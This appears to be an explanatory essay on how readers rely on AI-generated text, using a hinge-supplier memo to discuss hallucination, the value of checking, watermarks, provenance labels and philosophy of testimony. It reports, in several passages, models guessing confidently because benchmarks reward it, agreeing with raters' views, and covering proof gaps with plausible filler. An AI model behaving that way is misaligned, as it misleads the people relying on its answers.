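# How Readers Use AI-Generated Text, and Whether Labels of Origin Help

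## What does it mean to use a text's conclusions?

Generated text is text whose wording a language model chose, wholly or mostly. A language model is a computer program that has learned the patterns of written language from a huge collection of documents. The best-known products that run on one are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. People use them to draft letters, school essays, reports and business memos, and whoever receives the text often does not know how it was written. Some people think a good text is good whatever wrote it, while others want every generated text to carry a notice of its origin. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what readers want to do with the text.

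Most practical texts have a conclusion, which is what the reader is supposed to believe or do, as distinct from the reasons for it. Readers rely on a conclusion when they believe it or act on it. Their reliance is appropriate when they rely on the right conclusions and reject the wrong ones. Suppose a furniture maker needs a new supplier of hinges. Joan, who works in purchasing, pastes three suppliers' brochures into a chatbot and asks for a recommendation. The chatbot writes a thousand-word memo recommending a firm called Ardley. According to the memo, Ardley has the lowest price, delivers in three weeks, holds a current quality certificate and is reliable.

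### Fluent, cheap and sometimes false

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing* page. At each step the model computes how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the text so far is "The weather today was cold and". The word "sugary" is very unlikely to come next, "overcast" and "grey" are both quite likely, and a random number determines which of those two appears.

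In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace the falsehoods a language model produces, which researchers call hallucinations, to what developers train the program to do. They think its similarity to autocomplete explains very little, since people also speak one word at a time.

Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the program adjusts itself until its probabilities match a large body of text as closely as possible. Kalai and colleagues ask what would happen if every sentence in that text were true, and they prove that the program would still produce errors. Their proof goes by way of an easier task, sorting statements into true and false. Half of the statements in the task come from the training text and half are random plausible falsehoods. Anyone can turn a language model into a sorter by counting a statement as true when the model gives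 it a probability above a threshold, namely one divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. The model's error rate then obeys this bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

Here δ is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often the training text contains them. The researchers argue that pretraining makes this gap small. When facts follow a pattern, as spelling does, sorting true statements from false ones is easy and the bound is close to zero. Birthdays follow no pattern, so no sorter can do better than chance on a birthday that the training text never mentioned. The middle term is also tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that fits its training text well must therefore produce some false birthdays. The share of facts that appear exactly once in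 a text is a standard estimate of the share that never appear, so if 20% of birthdays occur only once in the training text, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A program that always answered "I don't know" would make no such errors, but it would be a very poor model of language.

In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the program, often with the aim of removing such errors. Kalai and colleagues blame scoring for the errors that remain. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, so a model that always guesses will, on average, outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when uncertain. If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average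 score only when the guess was more likely to be right than wrong. In May 2025 the researchers asked a leading open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and each confidently gave an incorrect one.

Those models are now old, and they answered without searching the web, which today's models can do. The analysis also covers models that search, but it does not show how much of the trouble comes from missing knowledge and how much from the reward for guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the two by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to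 other causes. It cites a mathematical proof that no language model can avoid false output on every possible input, and evidence that the human raters whose judgements steer post-training prefer responses that agree with them. If Joan's request hinted that she already liked Ardley, that alone may have biased the memo. The same review cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, but little of that uncertainty need show in the text, so an unreliable sentence can look exactly like a reliable one.

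Joan's memo contains both sorts of sentence. The model only had to copy the price from the brochure. Its statement about Ardley's reliability is more likely to be a guess, because a small regional firm may appear in the training text once or never, and Kalai and colleagues expect models to guess fluently about such subjects.

The polish costs almost nothing. A thousand words come to about 1,333 tokens. At the prices Anthropic listed in October 2026, writing them costs a little over one cent on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and about seven cents on the stronger Claude Fable 5.1. At OpenAI's September prices, GPT-6 Luna would write them for less than a tenth of a cent. Both companies also charge for input, so three long brochures of 25,000 tokens each would add 75 cents on Fable 5.1 and under one cent on Luna. Even the most expensive version costs less than a dollar, so for less than two dollars more,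 Joan could have two other memos, equally well written, in favour of the two suppliers that lost.

### Four things to do with one memo

Joan may treat the memo's recommendation as a proposal that might be right, and check it by means other than the memo itself before anyone acts on it. She asks Ardley for a written quotation, looks up the certificate with the body that issued it, and orders a box of samples to open and shut a few thousand times. If all goes well she buys, and the memo has shortened her search, whether a model or a colleague wrote it. She can settle the price with a phone call, but confirming that Ardley is reliable may take a year of deliveries. It is also easier to check that Ardley is good enough than that it is best, because nothing she learns about Ardley will reveal a cheaper, better fourth supplier that never sent a brochure.

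Her director does none of this. He reads the memo and signs the order, treating the recommendation as testimony, which means he accepts it because someone who must answer for it has made it. If Joan knows the hinge trade, or checked the memo line by line before she put her name to it, he can rely on her knowledge and her wish to keep her job. If she forwarded it unread, he can't, and he has no way to tell from the memo. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (LLM stands for large language model) starts from the premise that readers care above all about the human mind behind the words. It argues that, as of 2025, generated text has no such mind behind it, so people should not share it as if someone had written it. The director could reply that he cares whether the hinges hold, and that a model with a good record would suit him as well as a person, much as he trusts a thermometer without supposing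 that anyone vouches for it. That is a fair reply, but he can trust a thermometer because somebody has compared its past readings with the truth. He would need the same sort of record for the model on questions like this one, and he probably does not have it.

The memo may come up again at Joan's annual review, this time as evidence about Joan. Writing a clear comparison of three suppliers used to take a day's reading and some skill, so a manager could infer something about the writer from the memo. Polish of this sort is a signal, a feature readers use to judge a writer's ability or effort because it used to take time and skill to produce. Now that AI can produce such a memo for a few cents, that inference no longer holds, and the director could be right to choose Ardley for the hinges and still misjudge Joan.

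Some readers never rely on the conclusion. A teacher on a purchasing course could hand the memo to students and ask them to find the unsupported claims. Joan could write her own recommendation first and compare the two, for practice. If she had asked for the memo in the style of a Victorian sermon, her colleagues might read it for fun. A wrong recommendation does little harm in these cases, and the students might learn more from it than from a right one.

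Trouble tends to start when a text passes from one use to another. Joan generates the memo as a candidate and intends to check it, but she gets busy and forwards it unchanged with "see attached", and the director takes it as her word. The use can also change with a single reader, as when Joan checks the price, finds it exactly right, and accepts the certificate for that reason.

### Where the memo came from

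The director might reasonably want to know that a model wrote what he is reading. He may not be able to tell from the prose; Kaur (2026) observed in a CNN piece, *What does it mean to put a ‘watermark’ on AI text*, that machine and human writing are getting harder to tell apart. He lacks the memo's provenance, the record of where it came from and what happened to it afterwards. C2PA, an industry coalition that publishes an open standard for such records, defines provenance as "the facts about the history of a piece of digital content". For the memo, those facts might be that Claude drafted it from three brochures, and that Joan changed two sentences and pasted the rest into an email. Watermarks, detectors and labels are better thought of as ways to store this record, recover part of it, or show it to a reader, though people often use the words as if they all meant the record itself.

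Signed metadata is the fullest of them. It is a record attached to a file, with a cryptographic signature that stops matching if anyone alters the record or the file. C2PA's version, called Content Credentials, can list the tools used and the edits made. The weakness of signed metadata is that the record doesn't carry over when Joan copies the words into an email.

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words that readers cannot see but software with the right key can find. It stays with the words when they are copied. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes the same trade-off for images, where metadata can hold more information but watermarks survive more handling. In text, the pattern can exist only where the model had a free choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia*,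 where the next word has to be "Mathematica." The price and the delivery time in Joan's memo, which are all the director is interested in, therefore carry little or none of the watermark, which is mostly in the wording around them.

Even a clear watermark shows only that a model such as Claude probably helped produce the text at some point, and it cannot distinguish writing from heavy editing. If Joan had written the memo herself in Polish and asked Claude to translate it, Claude would have chosen every English word and the text would carry the watermark, though every judgement in it was Joan's. The absence of a watermark shows even less. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that the passage may be too short or someone may have paraphrased it. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, from October 2026, calls text watermarking and its detection early technologies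 with significant limitations.

A detector is software that estimates whether a text is AI-generated. Some detectors test for a watermark, which requires the watermark's key. Others work without a key by looking for stylistic habits, such as frequent use of the word "quietly", and can presumably misclassify text by a person who writes that way.

A label is a notice that the reader can see, such as "Drafted with AI, checked by Joan" at the foot of the memo. When the writer or publisher supplies it, it is usually called disclosure. A text can have a watermark without a label. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that Anthropic's newer Claude models at present put an invisible mark in their text, with no visible label and no way to switch the mark off. The director could not easily test for the mark, since Anthropic offers watermark detection only in a private preview, to some businesses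 and to bodies such as regulators, fact-checkers and schools.

Even if he had the complete and authentic history of the memo, he would not know whether Ardley's hinges are any good. According to C2PA, provenance information alone cannot tell anyone whether content is true. A valid credential shows that nobody has tampered with the record and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. It does not guarantee that the record is complete. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that a signed record of an image or video can be authentic and still omit an event that matters. Joan's generated memo could be right in every line, and a colleague whose brother owns Ardley could type a dishonest recommendation by hand.

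A text's origin might still be worth knowing. A director who learns that a model wrote the memo could ask Joan whether she looked up the certificate. He could also reject a sound recommendation, or sign anyway without asking. We need evidence about real readers to answer two questions. Does the usefulness of a generated text depend on what its reader does with it, as it seems to with the hinges? And can a label that gives only the text's origin help that reader use it well?

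## When does a generated text help its reader, and when does it harm?

Joan can ignore the recommendation to buy from Ardley, trust it and place the order, or check it and order only if it is right. Suppose following the recommendation would save the firm $100 on a small first order if it is right, and cost the firm $300 in returned furniture if it is wrong. It has an 80% chance of being right, and for $10 Joan can run a check that always shows whether the recommendation is right.

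If Joan ignores the memo, she gains nothing. If she trusts it, she averages 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = $20. If she checks it, she still saves $100 when the recommendation is right and loses nothing when it is wrong, because she doesn't order. Checking costs $10 every time, so she averages 0.8 × 100 − 10 = $70. If the loss were $1,000, perhaps because the hinges would fail only after the cupboards were in customers' kitchens, trusting the memo would average 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −$120, and Joan would do better to ignore it. Checking would still average $70, because it avoids the loss. The same memo can therefore gain a reader $70 on average if she checks it, or lose her $120 if she trusts it.

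The next table keeps the loss at $300 and the check at $10, and changes only the chance that the recommendation is right.

| Chance of being right | Ignore | Trust | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −$280 | −$5 |
| 30% | 0 | −$180 | $20 |
| 80% | 0 | $20 | $70 |
| 99% | 0 | $96 | $89 |

Memos that are wrong 70% of the time are still useful if Joan checks them. If they are right 99% of the time, the check isn't worth the effort, and she should place the order without checking.

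Two rules produce these results. Write p for the chance that the conclusion is right, G for the gain from acting on a right one, L for the loss from acting on a wrong one, and c for the cost of a check. Trusting is worth pG − (1 − p)L, and this is above zero when

p > L ÷ (G + L).

With a loss of $300, Joan should prefer trusting the memo to ignoring it only if it is right more than 75% of the time. With a loss of $1,000 the bar rises to about 91%. Checking is worth pG − c. The gain appears in both sums, so it cancels when we compare them, and checking beats trusting when

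c < (1 − p)L,

that is, when the check costs less than the chance of error times the loss. Here that product is $60, or $200 with the larger loss. The check also has to beat ignoring the memo, which it does when c is less than pG, or $80.

No real check is always right. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulates users of a search service who have the same three choices (accept, verify or discard), and assumes that their verdicts after a check are right 80% of the time. If Joan's check were also right 80% of the time, she would miss some good orders and place a few bad ones. Checking would be worth $42 with the $300 loss and $14 with the $1,000 loss, and it would still be her best choice in both cases.

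### What information is worth

A 1966 paper by Howard, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), explains how to calculate what a check is worth. Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal one uncertain fact. The most a decision maker should pay is the expected profit with the clairvoyant's help minus the expected profit without it, and no real test of that fact can be worth more. Joan expects to make $20 by trusting the memo and $80 with a free, perfect check, so she should pay the clairvoyant at most $60. With $1,000 at risk, she would otherwise ignore the memo and make nothing, so she should pay at most $80. The possible loss has more than tripled, but the most she should pay has risen by only a third, because she can avoid the loss for free by ignoring the memo.

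Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. The job could cost anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its cost before bidding would add 1/96 to that profit, and learning the rival's bid would add 27/96. The rival's bid is only twice as uncertain as the cost, but knowing it is worth 27 times as much because the company can then bid just below the rival or stay out. Likewise, a true sentence in Joan's memo is worth nothing to her for this order unless it could change what she orders.

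The mathematician David Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one source of information more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person using it can achieve any expected loss that the other source allows. He proved that this holds whenever someone with the first source could imitate the second by scrambling its results at random. Suppose one chatbot answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and another 60%. Anyone with the better chatbot can roll a die after each answer and reverse the answer on a one or a two. The result is right 60% of the time (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3), so the better chatbot is at least as useful for any decision. Blackwell also proved the converse for questions with two possible answers, showing that if one source is more informative, scrambling its results can imitate the other. Sherman and Stein then proved the converse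 for sources with a finite number of outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended it to sources with any number.

If Joan interprets the memo correctly and is free to ignore it, she cannot be worse off with it than without it, whoever or whatever wrote it. She can always make the decision she would have made without the memo.

Both conditions can fail. Suppose there is $1,000 at risk and Joan believes the memo is 95% likely to be right, when the true figure is 80%. She expects to gain $45 by trusting it, but on average she would lose $120. If a check costs $10, she will run it, because she expects it to save her 5% of $1,000, or $50. If it costs $60, she will skip it and place the order. A cheap enough check therefore protects even a reader who overestimates the memo. Such overconfidence is easy to provoke. In an experiment described in *To Believe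 or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw a generated explanation beside an AI's answer relied on the answers more, and caught fewer of the errors, than people who had only the source document. Joan also loses the freedom to ignore the memo if, say, her firm requires buyers to follow the chatbot's advice unless a manager signs an exception.

A more technical exception arises when the act of looking at information affects whether a decision succeeds. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that a decision made after looking at free information is, on average, at least as good as one made without it. The proof assumes that looking has no such effect, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion "clearly false". Ardley might raise its price, for example, if it hears that Joan has been asking about its certificate. This risk comes more from asking around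 than from reading, and a memo that Joan reads alone at her desk seems safe enough.

### Cheap checks and expensive ones

All of this depends on how hard a text is to check, which varies enormously. Mathematical proofs used to be among the hardest. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow remembers spending many hours as a student on a handwritten manuscript before he felt he had checked every step. He gave up on fully understanding some famous later proofs, and trusted the authors and whoever else had read them. That kind of trust is riskier with generated proofs. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that language models tend to cover gaps in an argument with plausible filler, since a model has no reputation to lose.

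A proof in Lean, a computer language for writing proofs, solves this problem. The author, human or machine, writes the argument in Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The program rejects any proof with a gap, however plausible the filler.

In October 2026 a model at OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had relied on since 1999. The hypothesis was that any method for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can come out true, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's paper gives a method whose time grows more slowly, and it came with a Lean proof. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the hypothesis was "toast", though he had not verified the proof himself.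 By then Anthropic had also published a refutation and two researchers had posted simpler proofs, so the Lean proof was not the only reason to accept the result. A Lean proof seems to have been the main reason to accept a different OpenAI proof, in quantum computing. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen, who had worked on that problem, presumed the proof correct because of its reported Lean version, before digesting the argument.

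The reader still has to check that the theorem the program verified is the one the paper describes, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Szeider made this check in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This check is far less work than reading a proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, checking the Lean translation of the results it covers means reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

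So a machine-checked proof is worth having whoever wrote it, at least for a reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true. It may be less useful to others. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm only tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. The algorithm therefore doesn't help a programmer who needs to solve 3-SAT faster, though a theorist whose results assumed the hypothesis urgently needs to know about it. A proof may also disappoint someone who wants to understand why the theorem is true. When Fortnow presented his hours of checking to his adviser, the adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition, which Fortnow didn't have.

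A generated biography is harder to check. Kalai and colleagues showed why models get obscure birthdays wrong, and a biography is full of similar facts that can't be checked by running a program. If it contains fifty independent facts, each 98% likely to be right, the chance that they are all right is only about 36%. A reader who needs only the year the subject moved to Chicago can look that up, but one who wants to publish the biography has to check all fifty facts, and for a private person there may be no source to check them against.

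Medical advice is even harder to check. Suppose a chatbot suggests that a patient stop taking one of his heart drugs. He can't test the advice without following it, and if he feels fine a month later, he still doesn't know whether he has made a mistake. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) attributes the cost of verification to slow feedback and scarce expertise, and predicts that for some tasks checking will be technically possible but not worthwhile. In our example, if the loss is 1,000 and a check costs 90, then checking is worth −10 and trusting −120, so the patient's best choice is to ignore the advice, even though it is right four times out of five. His cardiologist may need only a minute to check the same paragraph, and so could benefit from it. In the interviews reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a lack of expertise was also the usual reason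 people did not check.

AI-generated software tests fall somewhere between help and harm. A test is a short program that runs part of a larger program and reports whether it behaves as it should, and many programmers now ask a language model to write their tests. Ploeh blog argued in January 2026 that this often misses the point of testing. When people write a test before the feature it tests, they first watch it fail, which is evidence that the test can detect a fault. A model that writes tests for finished code skips this step, so the tests may all pass only because they can't detect faults. For example, a test that runs a discount calculator twice and compares the two answers will nearly always pass, even if the calculator gives every customer 90% off.

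A generated test that fails is useful straight away, because the programmer can investigate and will find a fault in either the program or the test. A test that passes is of little use until someone has seen it fail. The blog post recommends breaking the program on purpose, checking whether the test fails, and then undoing the change. This takes extra time, but a programmer who skips it may be worse off than one with no tests, because of what the post calls "a false sense of security".

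### Attention, other people and blame

The analysis above leaves out the time Joan spends reading the memo. Suppose reading a memo costs her $5 worth of time, and twenty arrive each week. One is worth $70 to her after she checks it and the rest are worthless, but she can't tell which is which until she has read them. Reading them all costs $100 and gains her $70, so she should stop opening them. If only the good memo had arrived, she would have come out $65 ahead, so the other nineteen cost her $65 even though she was free to ignore each one.

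This does not contradict Blackwell or Good, whose theorems are about free information. Wheeler argues that apparent exceptions to Good's principle leave out something the learner gives up in order to learn, and that the remedy is to count it. Once we do, Joan has to choose whether to open the memo at all, and the answer depends on what else is in her inbox. A text's usefulness therefore depends on how many other texts compete for its reader's attention, as well as on how the reader uses it. When a text costs only a few cents to write, there will be many others competing with it.

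Checking uses up attention too. Zerhoudi's simulated users have a limited budget of effort, and when it runs low they accept results they would have preferred to verify. They verified 34.5% of results with the budget and 70.2% without it. Those numbers follow from Zerhoudi's assumptions and don't measure how often real people check, but the mechanism is believable. *Alignment Debt* (2025) observes that research on verification has focused more on high-stakes fields such as medicine and law than on the cumulative burden of routine checking. One reader of the Forethought newsletter worried that people might eventually recognise, correctly, that they can't easily tell what is true, and stop trying.

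These calculations also count only the reader's gains and losses. Suppose bad hinges cause a total loss of $1,000, of which the firm bears $300 and its customers $700, and a check costs $70. For the firm, trusting the memo is worth $20 and checking is worth $10, so it trusts the memo. For the firm and its customers together, trusting is worth −$120 and checking is still worth $10. The firm's choice is sensible for itself but harms people who never saw the memo. In an uglier case, Ardley's sales manager might ask a chatbot for fifty glowing reviews from customers who don't exist, and the text would help him by deceiving the people who read them.

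These harms also come from what somebody does with the text, so the argument still holds, but only if "useful" always means useful to someone in particular. Whether a use is acceptable is a separate question. In a 1980 essay on risks to life, which Howard and Matheson also reprint, Howard wrote that only the person at risk, or an agent that person has chosen, may ethically use his methods to accept the risk. He would require anyone who wanted to impose a larger risk on others than society allows to show insurance that covered the damages. Bad hinges are less dangerous, but a similar remedy would work. If the firm had to compensate its customers, it would bear the full $1,000 loss and would pay for the check.

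If a text's value depends on its use, then a company that sells a careless writing tool, or a colleague who forwards a memo without reading it, can blame the reader for not checking. But a check that would have prevented a loss was not necessarily the reader's job. Very often the sender could have done it more cheaply. If Joan sends the memo to thirty branch managers and each spends $10 checking it, the firm spends $300 on a job that she could have done once for $10. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in scientific papers, where an author structures an argument once and every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it.

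Senders also influence most of the numbers a reader works with. Joan can make the recommendation more likely to be right by giving the chatbot better brochures, and easier to check by attaching Ardley's certificate and written quotation. She also affects how reliable the director thinks the memo is. If she writes that she has confirmed the certificate when she hasn't, he may reasonably sign, and the loss is her fault. If she writes "chatbot draft, nothing checked" and he signs anyway, much of the fault is his. The company that built the chatbot also shares the fault if its training rewarded confident guesses over "I don't know".

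## If the words are the same, does it matter who or what wrote them?

Suppose Joan spends a week on the hinge question. She telephones Ardley's customers, looks up the certificate and writes a memo recommending the firm. A chatbot generates the same memo, word for word, and a colleague forwards it unread. A director who checked everything would reach the same decision with either memo, but one who checked nothing should think Joan's recommendation more likely to be right.

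The memos Joan forwards can be more reliable than the chatbot's memos overall, even if she doesn't change a word. Say the chatbot's recommendations are right 80% of the time, and Joan has a test that gives the right verdict 80% of the time. She forwards a memo only if it passes. Out of 100 memos, 80 are right and 64 of those pass, while 20 are wrong and 4 of those pass. She forwards 68 memos, of which 64, or 94%, are right, because she would have held back any that failed.

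### Thinking, reputation and questions

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (November 2025), TsviBT similarly argues that thinking about a text can make it truer, but only if you would change the text on finding something wrong with it. TsviBT is arguing against the idea that "text screens off thought", which means that once readers have the words, knowing how they were produced tells them nothing more.

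TsviBT argues that readers want the thinking that produced the words, as well as words that are likely to be right. If Joan writes that Ardley's hinges "feel wrong somehow", her argument is poor and her claim may even be false, but the director can try to work out what she noticed. A generated memo would probably replace her remark with a smooth paragraph about build quality.

An assertion also puts the speaker's reputation at stake. Most of what people tell each other is hard to check, so we keep track of who has been right about which subjects. You might trust one friend about mathematics and another about photography. Joan can admit afterwards that she made a mistake, but in TsviBT's view she can't excuse it by explaining that a chatbot wrote the memo, because she let people take it as hers.

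Someone who makes an assertion can also answer questions about it, such as what else she considered and who told her. In TsviBT's example, David decides to shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got their stories from Eve, David has only one witness, though he thought he had two.

We can calculate the size of that mistake. Suppose the director thinks there is a 50% chance that Ardley is reliable, and asks two buyers who are each right 80% of the time and formed their views independently. If both say yes, the chance that they are right is 94%, by the same calculation as for Joan's test. If both repeated the answer of one chatbot that is right 80% of the time, the chance is still 80%. The chatbot may not help the director find the original witness either. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that training on human statements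 preserves their general patterns more consistently than it preserves who made them or what counted against them.

TsviBT is less convincing on whether anyone ever has a good reason to publish generated text. TsviBT argues that if the text contains surprises you haven't investigated, you don't know enough to post it. If you have investigated them, you could write something better yourself, and if there are no surprises, there is no reason to post it. But many people who have investigated a subject can't write well about it, particularly in a second language, and text without surprises can still be useful, such as instructions for an office coffee machine.

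### The reply from the comments

One commenter objected that most texts are about the world, and that what matters is how well they match it. If a future model, GPT-7, wrote a Lean proof of something important and reliably translated it into ordinary prose, the commenter would want to read it. The commenter would also want to read GPT-7's code for drawing a beautiful new fractal, or its forecasts in an area where it had already beaten human experts. The commenter thought the author would matter when a reader was judging a person, such as a job candidate, or wanted a real connection with the writer. Even so, the commenter wanted to know what GPT-7 had contributed in every case, and thought it bad to mislead readers about that.

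Another commenter compared two imaginary posts. One contains a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, the claim that you will always reach 1 if you keep halving a number when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Anyone with a computer can easily check the number, so it is just as valuable if a model found it. The other post collects Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, supposedly from interviews in nursing homes. If a model wrote those accounts, they are worthless, even if no reader could ever tell.

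Real texts mix the two kinds of sentence. The same commenter had noticed first-person claims in a post that a model had helped write, including one about spending time online unsupervised as a teenager. The writer then published the draft from before the model was involved, which contained the same claims word for word. Readers needed that draft to know that the claims were the writer's own testimony.

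TsviBT replied that the first commenter's lists left out some important cases. The main one was a person who makes a claim that is hard to verify and stakes their reputation on having weighed the evidence. The others were people who tell stories from experience and people who predict well but can't explain how. A third participant asked whether these were just more cases of judging the speaker or wanting a connection.

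In a sense they are, but when the director reads Joan's memo, he judges her character only to learn about hinges. When a claim is hard to check, the speaker's record is often the best evidence a reader has of whether it is true, so we can't separate texts about the world from texts whose author matters. The third participant had a better point about tenured academics, who can commit fraud without going to jail. If reputation is a weak safeguard for some people, their word deserves less trust too, and a model with a good record could deserve more.

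TsviBT pointed out that the part of a text that matters may contain very little information, so two different processes can agree on it by chance. Joan's memo picks one of three suppliers, and a random guess would match a careful buyer's choice one time in three. Somebody else doubted that two different processes would ever produce identical texts by accident, which is reasonable for a text like a sonnet.

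Authorship ought to matter least in mathematics, yet some mathematicians still object to AI-generated proofs. In October 2026, Karagila (2026) explained "Why I don't trust Lean code from AI" in *Blog posts from 2026*, having declined to read a generated Lean proof that accompanied an OpenAI paper on a question in set theory. Some readers thought this refusal was a reason to disregard the criticism. They have a point about whether the theorem is true, since Lean checks code the same way whoever wrote it. But Karagila is still free to decide that the proof isn't worth a mathematician's time.

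### When may a hearer simply believe?

Philosophers debated when to trust other people's word long before chatbots existed. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall 2026), a master's thesis, describes the main positions. Reductionists such as Elizabeth Fricker think a hearer needs positive reasons to consider a speaker reliable. On this view, if a friend reports seeing flying saucers, the hearer should believe her only if the best explanation of her remark is that she is sincere and knows what she is talking about, rather than joking or mistaken.

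C. A. J. Coady, by contrast, treats testimony as a basic source of knowledge, in many respects like perception and memory, according to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*. On views like his, we may believe what people tell us unless something counts against it. Defenders of default trust often mention children, who learn a great deal from parents and teachers long before they can vet them. Jennifer Lackey combines the two positions, requiring that the speaker actually be reliable and that the hearer have at least weak reasons for believing.

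Fricker's test is awkward to apply to a forwarded memo because it involves two parties. The director has to judge mostly the chatbot's competence, but also Joan's sincerity, which depends on whether she meant to vouch for the memo when she wrote "see attached".

Default trust seems easier on the director, but the reasons for it don't transfer well to AI-generated text. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid defended it by arguing that people naturally tend to tell the truth, and that even liars tell the truth more often than they lie. A model that learned from people's writing should pick up some of that accuracy on subjects many people have written about, but little has been written about a small hinge maker.

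People who trust by default also need some protection against gullibility. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson imagine a woman, Smith, who believes what people tell her unless a buzzer goes off, which happens whenever a claim is unreliable. Most of us rely on cruder warning signs, such as hesitation, vagueness and a salesman's eagerness, and a fluent memo is unlikely to show them.

Lackey's conditions look the easiest for a model to meet. It could be reliable, and a director who had seen its record on similar questions would have reasons to believe its answer. DuVall is stricter and concludes that a belief based only on a model's output is unjustified on any of these accounts.

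Yet DuVall also argues that a model can be a credible expert. Under Alvin Goldman's influential definition, an expert must have a large store of knowledge in a field and the skill to apply it to new questions, and DuVall thinks some models meet this definition in some fields. A model that is an expert in organic chemistry may not be one in combinatorics, and another model may be an expert in neither, so users have to establish expertise for each model and field.

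Goldman also asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. Suppose the chatbot recommends Ardley and the workshop foreman recommends a rival. Goldman suggested looking at how well each argues, whether other experts agree with them, and their credentials, biases and track records.

A well-argued case is almost no help to the director, since the chatbot could write an equally polished one for the rival. Agreement from three other chatbots may be weak evidence if they learned from the same documents. The foreman may have a cousin at the rival firm, and the chatbot may have favoured whichever supplier Joan seemed to like. That leaves credentials, which the foreman may have, and track records. The director probably knows how the foreman's past choices turned out, and he could check the chatbot's too if someone had kept a record of them.

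Authorship may matter less for some moral questions than for plain matters of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* notes that you can certainly learn from a friend that the taco truck is open, but that it is far less clear whether your friend's word alone can justify believing that eating carne asada is wrong, or that the mural on the truck is beautiful. If a friend's word isn't enough, the reader has to weigh the reasons anyway, and a generated argument against eating meat could be as good as a human one.

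### Does a model assert anything?

Many philosophers hold that chatbots make assertions. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) cites nearly a dozen works that say so, and gives the main objection, which comes from Bernard Williams. On his account, to assert something is to decide to say what you believe, or what you don't, and it isn't obvious that a model decides or believes anything. Someone sympathetic to the view can grant this, call the model's output "quasi-assertion", and argue that when all goes well it transmits information just as a human assertion does.

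*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes the objection further, arguing that words have literal meaning only if the right kind of intention lies behind them, and that models can't plausibly have such intentions. But it also accepts that readers can get true beliefs and even knowledge from the output. So even if the argument succeeds, the director can still learn a price from a memo that has no literal meaning.

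Responsibility is harder to do without. DuVall reports that Fricker, in a 2025 paper, argues that AI systems can't testify because they have no communicative intentions and can't answer for what they produce. Robert Sparrow and Gene Flenady argue that an AI's output can justify a belief only if some human takes responsibility for it. This requirement seems too strict for a model with a good record, but it suits the director, who has no such record to rely on and needs Joan to take responsibility for the memo.

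*ChatGPT is bullshit*, a 2024 paper by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, makes a ruder version of the complaint. They use the word in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, in which a liar cares what the truth is and tries to hide it, while a bullshitter pays it no attention. They argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths, and if it has some, its design directs them towards convincing text instead of accurate text. They call this indifference "soft bullshit", and reserve "hard bullshit" for cases where the speaker also means to mislead people about what he is up to. They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests a malfunction, when the same process produces both true and false sentences.

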